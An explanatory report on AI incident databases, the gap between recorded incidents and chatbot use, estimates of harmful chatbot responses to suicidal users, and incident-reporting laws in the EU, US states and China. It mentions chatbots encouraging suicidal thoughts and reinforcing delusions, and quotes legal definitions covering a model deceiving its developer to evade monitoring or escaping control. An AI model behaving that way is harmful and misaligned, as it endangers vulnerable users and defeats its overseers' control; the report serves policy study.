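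A newspaper could cover a case within a week and the database's editors could still reach it a year later, so this delay doesn't show how long journalists took to notice. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page has a separate chart of "reporting lag", the time between an incident and the first published report about it. Atherton explains that some of the new entries came from working through older reporting, and describes the batch as including "previously reported chatbot harms".

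Allmendinger and colleagues measured a third interval, from the start of the harm to the date under which a database lists the incident. The median was 117 days where they knew both dates, and the middle half of cases ranged from 5 to 485 days. In one case, hackers persuaded Meta's support chatbot to hand over other people's Instagram accounts. The researchers date the start of the harm to 17 April 2026, while the AI Incident Database lists the incident under 31 May. Some of the dates in the table may also be later than the first harm, which would make the actual delays longer.

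Late entries distort any chart of recent trends. A count of chatbot incidents from the first half of 2025, made at the end of April 2026, would have missed six cases from this group alone. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republishes the database's yearly counts, warns that the numbers for past years keep changing. A dip in the latest months may therefore only mean that the editors haven't yet added all the incidents. Counting by date of entry is no better, because it would place those six cases in the middle of 2026.

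Some cases are added sooner. A school shooting took place in British Columbia on 10 February 2026, and by the end of April the database had an entry alleging that OpenAI had failed to alert the police, as Atherton records in the previous roundup.

The mix of entries also depends on what the editors decided to look for. While checking reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton worked backwards through the local press and found many older cases. Judging by their titles, 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, while 11 belong to the chatbot group. Atherton cautions that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurred in a country, at a company or during the period. The same caution applies to the database's growth. Its editors had added 108 entries in the three months to January and 109 in the three months after that.

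### Two studies of the combined records

Researchers who need more incidents combine the databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 incidents in which AI plausibly harmed someone under 18 or put them at credible risk: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

Jiao and colleagues coded every incident by hand for the type of harm and the main failure behind it. Two coders worked separately on a sample of 150 incidents. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failures, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The team therefore treats its findings on failures as provisional.

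They attributed 779 incidents (59%) mainly to how people and organisations deployed, governed or related to a system, and 196 (15%) to a technical failure of the model. In one of their examples, a companion chatbot could pass a safety check on each reply and still make a user emotionally dependent over several weeks.

The most common specific harm to individual children was sexualization, with 316 incidents, often through fake nude images. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79. Jiao and colleagues warn against reading these counts as a ranking of the harms themselves, because slow harms such as dependence are under-reported. Many of the children had never used the AI system involved, so the study is only partly about chatbots. Its coverage also depends on the OECD monitor's criteria for what is news, since 86% of its incidents come from that monitor.

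Allmendinger and colleagues also used all three catalogues to compare 1,901 incidents with US securities filings. They included only incidents in which a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event, and checked whether those reports mentioned that type of risk. In half of the cases, the filings never did. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security holes, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The share of incidents whose risk type was missing from the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

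The results are less encouraging for chatbots. Filings by Alphabet, Meta and Snap largely omitted the risk that people would rely on their chatbots in unsafe ways. OpenAI is not in the sample because it was privately held, although the researchers linked it to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. The test for coverage was also lenient, since a filing only had to name the type of risk. A general warning about "harmful content" counted as covering the exchange in which Gemini told a student to die.

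Neither study can show how many incidents the databases miss, because both start with incidents that had already become public. To estimate that number, researchers would need to take cases from an independent source, such as companies' internal records or a survey of users, and check how many appear in the databases.

### Whose harm gets recorded

The 11 entries in Atherton's chatbot group show which kinds of cases get recorded. Eight involve a killing, a suicide or an attempt at either. None is mainly about the gradual dependence that the attorneys general allege in their suits against OpenAI, though the previous batch had one such case, a user who spent more than 20 hours a week with a customised ChatGPT "boyfriend". Nine of the 11 name ChatGPT, OpenAI or one of its models. ChatGPT has a very large share of users, so it would appear in many cases even if the records were complete. But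 reporters and lawyers are also more likely to ask about a product they have heard of, so a small company's companion app may go unnoticed even if it is more dangerous per user.

The bias towards English-language reports also causes the database to miss incidents. In early 2026, Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and found Croatian deepfake scams from 2023 and 2024 that the database had missed. This suggests similar gaps for other languages, and probably for chatbots as well as deepfakes, but it doesn't show how large they are. Atherton describes the record as "always a fraction" of what goes unreported or under-reported.

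The companies involved could fill in some of the missing facts, but they seldom do. The AI Incident Database began tagging official responses to incidents, a practice borrowed from cybersecurity, hoping that developers and deployers would add details. *From Incidents to Insights (2025)*, a study of 962 incidents in the database, reports that it had received very few responses. Editors can attach a company's public statement, as they did with OpenAI's statement on the Raine case, but a statement written for the public during a lawsuit is much less useful than an engineer's account of what failed.

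McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames the fear of liability described earlier. Many companies collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, without using the word "harm", rather than frank accounts of what went wrong. The database's founders had expected companies and governments to share such material, but eight years later McGregor concedes that this has not happened as they hoped.

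### What the databases have made possible

Even so, the databases have given researchers and officials a shared set of cases. Without them, neither of the two studies would have been practical. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, credits the AI Incident Database with helping to lay the foundations for the OECD's common reporting framework, which led to work on incident standards at two standards bodies, ETSI and ISO. The Guardian used the database's analysis in a story about deepfake fraud on an "industrial scale". McGregor also reports that the database's users include central banks, intergovernmental organisations and companies.

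The records are most useful for showing that a kind of failure exists and how it unfolds. One well-documented case can show the maker of a companion chatbot that long conversations need testing, whether the database holds 2% or 50% of similar cases. Estimating how common the failure is requires a different source.

With language models, sorting these records takes much less work. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* argues for automating it because the number of reports could grow dramatically and because models can reclassify old cases when researchers adopt new categories. How well models classify incidents depends on the category. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently classified ten incidents and then agreed on a final answer for each. The researchers graded eight models against those answers.

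The two reviewers' agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect and close answers earn partial credit. Several models did at least as well, but that standard is low, and such weak agreement makes any chart of severity unreliable, no matter who does the rating. The reviewers' agreement on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act was 0.56, while four of the eight models did worse than chance. After the team added five clarifications to the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five classification schemes. However, the team tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents it had used to develop them, and it plans a larger test with separate cases.

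Allmendinger and colleagues had stronger results with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They gave it a detailed codebook and required an exact quotation from the record for every label. On 100 incidents, it agreed with a human coder at a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. The OECD's published method still lists models from 2024 and early 2025, so switching to a newer model might well remove some of the doubtful entries.

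Better models mainly help with capture and scope, the last two of the six filters that a harmful event must pass. They can search more languages and spot more duplicates, but they can't classify facts that nobody has published. Jiao and colleagues could not assign an individual harm to 112 of their 1,331 incidents because the reports contained too little detail. MIT's *Incident Timeline* cautions that the depth of the reports varies and that voluntary submission biases the sample.

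People still have to find and check many of the cases, and there is little money for that. In 2024, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the existing databases as relying mainly on reports from the public, volunteer data entry and inconsistent donations. The AI Incident Database still appeals for donations at the end of its roundups, and a charity, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, supports the OECD's monitor. How well the AI Incident Database covers a country therefore depends partly on whether an editor has had time to search that country's press.

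## Are chatbots becoming more harmful, or only more used?

Editors added 109 incidents to the AI Incident Database between February and April 2026, and 148 between May and July. That is a rise of 36%, but it doesn't show that AI became 36% more harmful, or more harmful at all. A count of incidents mixes three things, which Mengesha and colleagues set out to separate: how readily people notice and report harm, how much they use AI, and how much harm each use does. Put as a formula:

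recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm recorded

A 36% rise could come from 36% more use of equally safe products, or from twice as much use of products that had become about a third safer (2 × 0.68 = 1.36). Part of this rise probably reflects better recording, such as the search through Kosovo's local press.

The best-measured chatbot harm is a bad response to someone who is thinking about suicide. Such responses probably became less common per conversation during 2025, while the number of conversations roughly tripled. There is fairly good evidence that the rate fell, but poor evidence of how much.

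### Separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues borrow their method from epidemiology, which also has to work with incomplete reports and populations of unknown size. The analyst first writes a "monitoring question" with four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (the harm to be counted) and the timeframe. For the bank in the earlier example, the question could be "How many customers who ask the chatbot about disputing a payment miss the deadline each month because of its answer?" "Are chatbots dangerous for teenagers?" would not qualify because it doesn't specify which harm to count or over what period.

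The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best available of three tiers of evidence. The first tier is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as a crash register. The second is a combination of partial sources, and the third is a plausible range given by experts. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst gives no estimate. The result has the same confidence level as the weaker of the two estimates.

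Dividing harm by exposure gives harm per use, and the two trends together place the question in one of four trajectories.

| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating: needs urgent attention | Mitigating: keep monitoring closely |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating: protect those still exposed | Receding: continue the current approach |

An analyst who cannot tell which way either trend is going labels the question "unclassifiable". The labels describe direction, not scale, so a harm labeled "mitigating" can still be large and growing in total.

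Self-driving cars show how the method works with good data. US companies have to report certain crashes, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles over the same period. So although crashes nearly doubled, crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

### The case of US users and self-harm

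For chatbots, Mengesha and colleagues consider conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate how many of these conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, involved the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them. No source counts these conversations directly, so the estimate belongs to the second tier.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The newsletter Platformer calculated that this came to about 1.2 million people a week, based on the more than 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

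In December 2025, ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users, of whom about 18%, or 153 million, were in the United States. ChatGPT accounted for a little over 60% of visits to the main chatbots, so the total for all chatbots was about 243 million US users. If 0.15% of them had such a conversation, there were about 365,000 conversations a week. Mengesha and colleagues repeat this calculation for every month, using linear interpolation to fill gaps in the user figures, and add up the monthly totals.

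They then estimate the share of conversations that went badly from OpenAI's test results for successive default models: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 140 million in January | 300 million in January, about 850 million in December |
| Relevant US conversations, all chatbots | About 4 million | About 12 million |
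| Assumed share of undesired responses | 60% | 60%, then 20%, then 8% |
| Conversations with an undesired response | About 2.4 million | About 4 million |
| Undesired responses per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% |

Exposure tripled and the total number of bad responses grew by a factor of about 1.7, so harm per conversation fell to 1.7/3, or a little under 0.6, of its earlier level. The paper inverts this ratio as "3/1.7 = 0.55", but the error doesn't affect the classification, which is "mitigating".

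To allow for error, Mengesha and colleagues treat each harm estimate as uncertain by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. A factor of two means the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and double the estimate. Their software draws random values from these ranges many times and classifies each draw. The resulting probabilities are 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. The two trajectories in which exposure falls have probabilities close to zero.

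The published inputs imply that harm per conversation fell in about 82% of draws and rose in about 14%. The method subtracts the second figure from the first and counts only the difference, a little under 69%, as classifiable. The remaining 31.6% is therefore not the share of draws without a clear trend. The subtraction is a deliberate penalty for not knowing the direction, and it makes the result look less certain than the draws do.

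The yearly totals also hide a peak. On the same assumptions, US users received about 31,000 undesired responses a week in January 2024 and around 140,000 a week by July 2025. The weekly number dropped by roughly two thirds when the default model changed in August, and by December it had fallen to about 29,000. The total for 2025 was higher than for 2024 only because of the first seven months. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a spike that reverses within a period.

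### Millions of conversations, a handful of cases

The same researchers searched two incident databases for matching cases, using a language model for the initial screening of the AI Incident Database. The search of that database found two matches for 2024, both suicides, and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three were reports of safety tests, and three were "composite narratives", which describe a general pattern. One of these narratives was about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

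These composite entries distorted the totals. The software estimates how many instances of harm each entry represents, and its total rose from two for 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, almost entirely because of two composite entries. The OECD monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed composites and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

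Dividing 4 million by six would not give the rate of under-reporting, because the estimate counts conversations in which a chatbot responded badly, while the databases count people who came to harm. Most such conversations presumably do not end in an injury, and a single death may follow dozens of them. A bad response alone would not usually qualify for the AI Incident Database.

Individual cases tripled from 2024 to 2025 in both databases, from two to six in one and from one to three in the other. Exposure also tripled, but these counts are too small to show that chatbots were as dangerous in 2025 as in 2024. One more death in 2024 would have changed the result, and editors were still adding cases from 2025 in the middle of 2026. The researchers' procedure calls for drawing no conclusion when either period has fewer than three matches, as 2024 does in both databases.

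### How much the estimate depends on OpenAI

Mengesha and colleagues calculate harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired responses. When they then divide harm by exposure, the number of conversations largely cancels out, leaving an average of the assumed failure rates, weighted towards the busier months. The fall from 60% to 33% is therefore essentially a fall in the failure rates from OpenAI's tests, and better user statistics would do little to confirm or refute it.

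Those scores come from conversations that OpenAI selected because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The true failure rate in 2024 was therefore probably well below 60%. If the failure rate in ordinary conversations was a tenth of the measured rate in both 2024 and 2025, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000 instead of 2.4 million and 4 million.

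Results that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic published in December 2025 show how much a model's measured failure rate depends on the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 responded inappropriately to 2.8% of single messages with clear risk and in 44% of longer scenarios. The rate was 64% when the company had the model continue real conversations, many of which older models had already handled badly. Applied to 4 million conversations, these rates would give between 112,000 and about 2.6 million bad responses from the same model.

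The change in the failure rate between the two years is more reliable than the rate itself, because an error that inflates both years' rates by the same factor cancels out. If hard tests exaggerate failure tenfold in both years, the measured rate still falls by the same proportion as the true rate. But the error may have changed, because a company can improve faster on the kinds of conversation it tests than on the ones it doesn't.

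OpenAI's other measurements suggest a smaller improvement than the 87% fall, from 60% to 8%, used in the calculation. When clinicians compared the October 2025 model with GPT-4o, the main model in the earlier period, they found only 52% fewer undesired answers in hard conversations about suicide and self-harm. If they were right, the rate fell from 60% to about 29%, and the average for 2025 would be between 40% and 50%. That would mean 5 or 6 million bad responses that year. Clinicians also agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, so their judgments are not precise enough to support a failure rate of 8%.

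Applying the 0.15% to both years is also a simplification. OpenAI published it as an initial estimate for October 2025 and said that even small differences in measurement could change it significantly. It covers explicit signs of planning or intent, a narrower category than seeking support over suicidal thoughts. People may also have confided in chatbots less in 2024. A survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite found that the share of US adults who had used chatbots for health information doubled between 2024 and December 2025, to 32%. If the share of users with suicidal conversations had also doubled, there would have been only about 2 million such conversations in 2024. The total number of bad responses would then have more than tripled by 2025, instead of rising by two thirds. Harm per conversation would still have fallen, because the correction lowers the 2024 figures for harm and exposure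 by the same proportion.

The estimate also applies OpenAI's figures to every other company. This matters more for the end of 2025, when ChatGPT had about 60% of users, than for 2024, when it had about 80%. If the rate for all other chatbots had stayed at 60% while ChatGPT improved, the combined rate for 2025 would have been about 42%, still lower than the year before. The combined rate would have risen only if other chatbots had become considerably worse, or if people at risk had moved to them in large numbers.

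That second possibility is a concern for teenagers, who are the users in most of the prominent suicide cases. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and tend to agree with the user, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. In a Pew survey reported by Scientific American, 59% of US teenagers used ChatGPT, 23% Gemini and 20% Meta AI. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers and character platforms separately, because average harm across all users could fall while one group fares worse.

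### What newer tests add

Independent tests in 2026 support the view that models have improved. In the largest, Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants that eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

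The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce gave every model the same simulated users, so the comparison doesn't depend on who used which chatbot. The absolute rates don't indicate how often this happens in ordinary use, because many of the 157 simulated users were designed as difficult cases. Transluce could test the older models only through developers' paid APIs, not in the apps where most people had used them.

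The remaining failures are mostly in situations where the risk is less obvious. Transluce found that recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that users were writing about themselves, and occasionally helped with farewell notes. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that six models tested by Mpathic, using 300 role plays by 50 clinicians, generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. Nix's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (2026) covers research that found chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. OpenAI's 0.15% covers only explicit signs, so a calculation based on it would miss many of the conversations in which current models do worst.

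New safeguards don't always help either. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that was designed to alert parents to dangerous chats. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* compared responses to more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and found that some protections had got worse. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests had probably ended by then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. The testers countered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Even a delay of a few hours would matter to a parent who links an account during a crisis.

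### The figures companies do and don't publish

In the post that gave the 0.15% figure for suicidal planning or intent, OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The categories overlap, so the percentages cannot be added together. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week. If the shares had stayed the same, about 1.5 million of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and about 700,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the shares may well have changed in a year. In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use, but the statistics that 凤凰网 relays from it measure time spent, not distress. Teenagers used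 ChatGPT for an average of under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% of teenage users went on for more than three hours without a break.

Anthropic's December 2025 post gives detailed test results but not the share of users in distress. As of May 2026, Google had not released a figure for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot, comparable to OpenAI's, according to Mengesha and colleagues. OpenAI and Anthropic shared more data for the Transluce study. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that the companies scanned a week of their users' chats and passed on anonymised patterns, but not the conversations. Transluce has published a dataset on how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, which outside researchers can use to check their assumptions.

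There is even less evidence on most other harms. Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on AI-enabled cyberattacks on financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and investment scams using deepfakes, and could not classify any of them. A review of 119 studies of chatbots and mental health concluded that the rate of false answers and sycophancy remains unclear, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *The Unproven Cure* (2026). Some individual tests have measured a rate, such as one in which physicians judged 13.5% of GPT-4o's answers to medical questions unsafe. But researchers would have to repeat such a test on later models to find a trend, and would need to know how many people follow the advice to estimate how many are harmed.

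OpenAI may already have the most useful missing figure on self-harm, which is how often its chatbot gives undesired responses. It estimated that its safeguards and the October 2025 model had cut undesired responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%, and it says the improvements appeared in real traffic as well as in tests. To calculate that percentage, the company needed some measure of the failure rate before and after, but it published only the change. If it published both rates, outsiders could replace the 60% and the 8% with figures from ordinary conversations. If other companies did the same every quarter, with a stable definition and an outside check on a random sample, a rise in harm per conversation could become visible within months.

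## What must companies report today, to whom and how fast?

Companies publish such figures only if they choose to. They are legally required to report some individual events, but which ones are very different in the EU and the US states. EU law probably requires a company to tell a regulator about a death that follows months of conversations with its chatbot, but none of the US laws below does.

### The duties side by side

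The table covers laws in force and enacted laws that take effect later. In EU law, a "provider" is the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. The three US frontier laws (SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315) apply to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face fines for failing to report.

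| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code of Practice | AI Office | No duty to publish reports | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
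| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority or AI Office | No duty to publish reports | National penalties, or AI Office fines |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Up to $1 million |
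| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, as in California | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; for imminent danger, as in California | Yearly anonymised summary from 2029 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
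| California SB 243 (reports from 1 July 2027) | Operators of companion chatbots | None; a yearly report | Yearly | Office of Suicide Prevention | Data from the reports | Lawsuits by injured people |
| US securities rule | Public companies | Cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it does | Securities and Exchange Commission | The disclosure itself | Securities enforcement |
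| US state breach laws | Companies holding personal data | Exposure of certain personal data | Varies | The people affected, sometimes regulators | Varies | Varies |
| China's generative AI measures, Article 14 | Providers of generative AI services | Unlawful content or misuse by users | No fixed number of days | Relevant authorities | No duty to publish reports | Set by other Chinese laws |

Most of these duties apply to the company that trained the model. A start-up that pays to use another company's model and sells it as a companion chatbot does not have to report anything under the three frontier laws, even if the start-up wrote the instructions that caused the harm.

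### What counts as serious in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

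Sidhu and colleagues reproduce the definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

- the death of a person or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

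A single death meets the definition, and "indirectly" can include harm caused by what a chatbot tells people. But the definition does not specify how weak an indirect link can be. It also refers to AI systems, while Article 55 applies to the providers of models. If a bank's own instructions caused its chatbot's wrong answer, the model's provider could argue that it did not have to report the incident.

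The definition leaves out near misses. Mengesha and colleagues argue that it also leaves out many harms most people would call serious. A user who gives up friends and sleep for a chatbot may never suffer "serious harm" to health in the legal sense. Whether security failures count is also disputed. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but only in non-binding guidance.

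The details come from the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, signatories report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Each report covers the timeline, the people affected, the model's role in the incident, the root cause and the corrections made.

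Signatories must also look for incidents by following news reports, research papers and incident databases, and by giving users and downstream developers a way to report problems. This matters more than whether the deadline is two days or 15, because no deadline starts while a company is unaware of the harm.

### What the Digital Omnibus did to Article 73

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines by their use, such as screening job applicants, or by their role in a regulated product, such as a medical device. General-purpose chatbots are not normally classed as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a death within ten days and most other serious incidents within 15 days.

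Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Their best-known change postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but it is not immediately clear whether the postponement covers Article 73.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), as adopted, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it has applied since 2 August 2026.

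But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the postponed Section 1. Under the amended Article 111, if a system is already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply, the Act covers its operator only if the design changes significantly after that date, with exceptions including systems for public authorities. A recruitment chatbot launched today therefore falls outside Article 73 for now, and will stay outside it unless its design changes significantly.

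So Article 73 is in force but binds almost nobody before December 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* calls the arrangement a "grace period", which fits this reading. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plans that providers of high-risk systems will need.

The Omnibus also changed who receives the reports. If one company makes both the model and the high-risk system built on it, it generally reports to the AI Office, which must pass the information to a national authority. A start-up that builds a similar system on another company's model reports directly to a national authority. Reports about the same fault in the same model can therefore go to different offices, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that no one has a mandate to combine or publish the reports made under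 Articles 55 and 73.

### Three states, one definition

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, almost word for word. The text of the Californian law is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI legislation. It lists four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
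2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. "Loss of control of a frontier model" causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The second and fourth depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which has two parts. The model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. Information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count.

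The deadlines differ more than the definitions. California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" an incident, which Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) takes to mean that the incident has definitely happened. Under the current wording of New York's rule, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support "a reasonable belief" that one has. Illinois uses the reasonable-belief starting point.

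Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that an incident has probably happened and confirms it on 20 March. Its report would be due by 4 March in New York and Illinois. In California, it would be due by 4 April, according to Route Fifty's reading of the law.

California's version of the 24-hour rule covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It therefore does not apply when a user tells a chatbot about a plan to die that night. Fischer and Presta describe the rule more broadly, as covering any accident that poses such a risk.

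The forms are short, covering the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally. They have no required field for the number of people harmed, the cause or the correction, all of which another company would need in order to learn from the report. The public can also report incidents, but the agencies only have to review developers' reports.

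Individual reports are exempt from public records laws in all three states. The yearly summaries must be anonymised and must leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. Because the laws cover only a few companies, those summaries may contain very little.

Enforcement is weak, especially in California. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company subject to it. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but face no fine under the law if they don't. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes a little further by requiring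 independent auditors, from 2028, to examine each large developer's safety framework, including its procedures for identifying and responding to incidents.

### A yearly count for companion chatbots

California's SB 243 covers harms closer to those in the lawsuits against chatbot companies. From 1 July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), the report must include the number of times the operator referred users to a crisis service and the operator's procedures for handling users' suicidal thoughts and controlling the chatbot's replies about them. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* also requires the office to post data from the reports online and allows people injured by an operator's violation of the law to sue.

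The number of referrals is a poor measure of harm. It also rises if the chatbot becomes more popular or better at offering help, and it would be zero for a chatbot that never referred anyone, even if its users were harmed. OpenAI counted 100 or more pointers to help in Adam Raine's conversations. If each had been a formal referral, he alone would have added at least 100 to the total.

An earlier version of the bill would have produced better data. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, operators would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts among users and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. Independent auditors would have checked compliance. A later analysis lists only referrals and procedures as items operators must report.

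It is also unclear whether the law covers general-purpose chatbots. The later analysis contrasts ChatGPT and Gemini with products marketed as companions, such as Replika and Character.AI. But the statutory definition depends on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs, not on how the company markets it, so there is a good case that ChatGPT qualifies. If the law excludes general-purpose chatbots, the reports will not cover the product named in most of the recent database entries.

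California has since restricted the products themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom signed child-protection bills in September that include limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026), *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

### Older US laws, and other countries

Older US laws apply to AI companies as to any other business. Merken and Scarcella's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026), a Reuters explainer, describes the two main ones. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people after certain personal data has been exposed, and some also require them to notify regulators.

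These laws would cover a chatbot that leaked users' medical conversations, if state law protects that kind of data, but not one that gave the same users harmful medical advice. Merken and Scarcella found no broad US requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to promptly remove unlawful content, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report both the incident and any misuse by users to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. Separate rules on synthetic media require similar reports to the country's internet regulator. The institute regards this system as designed for policing information rather than for catastrophic risks.

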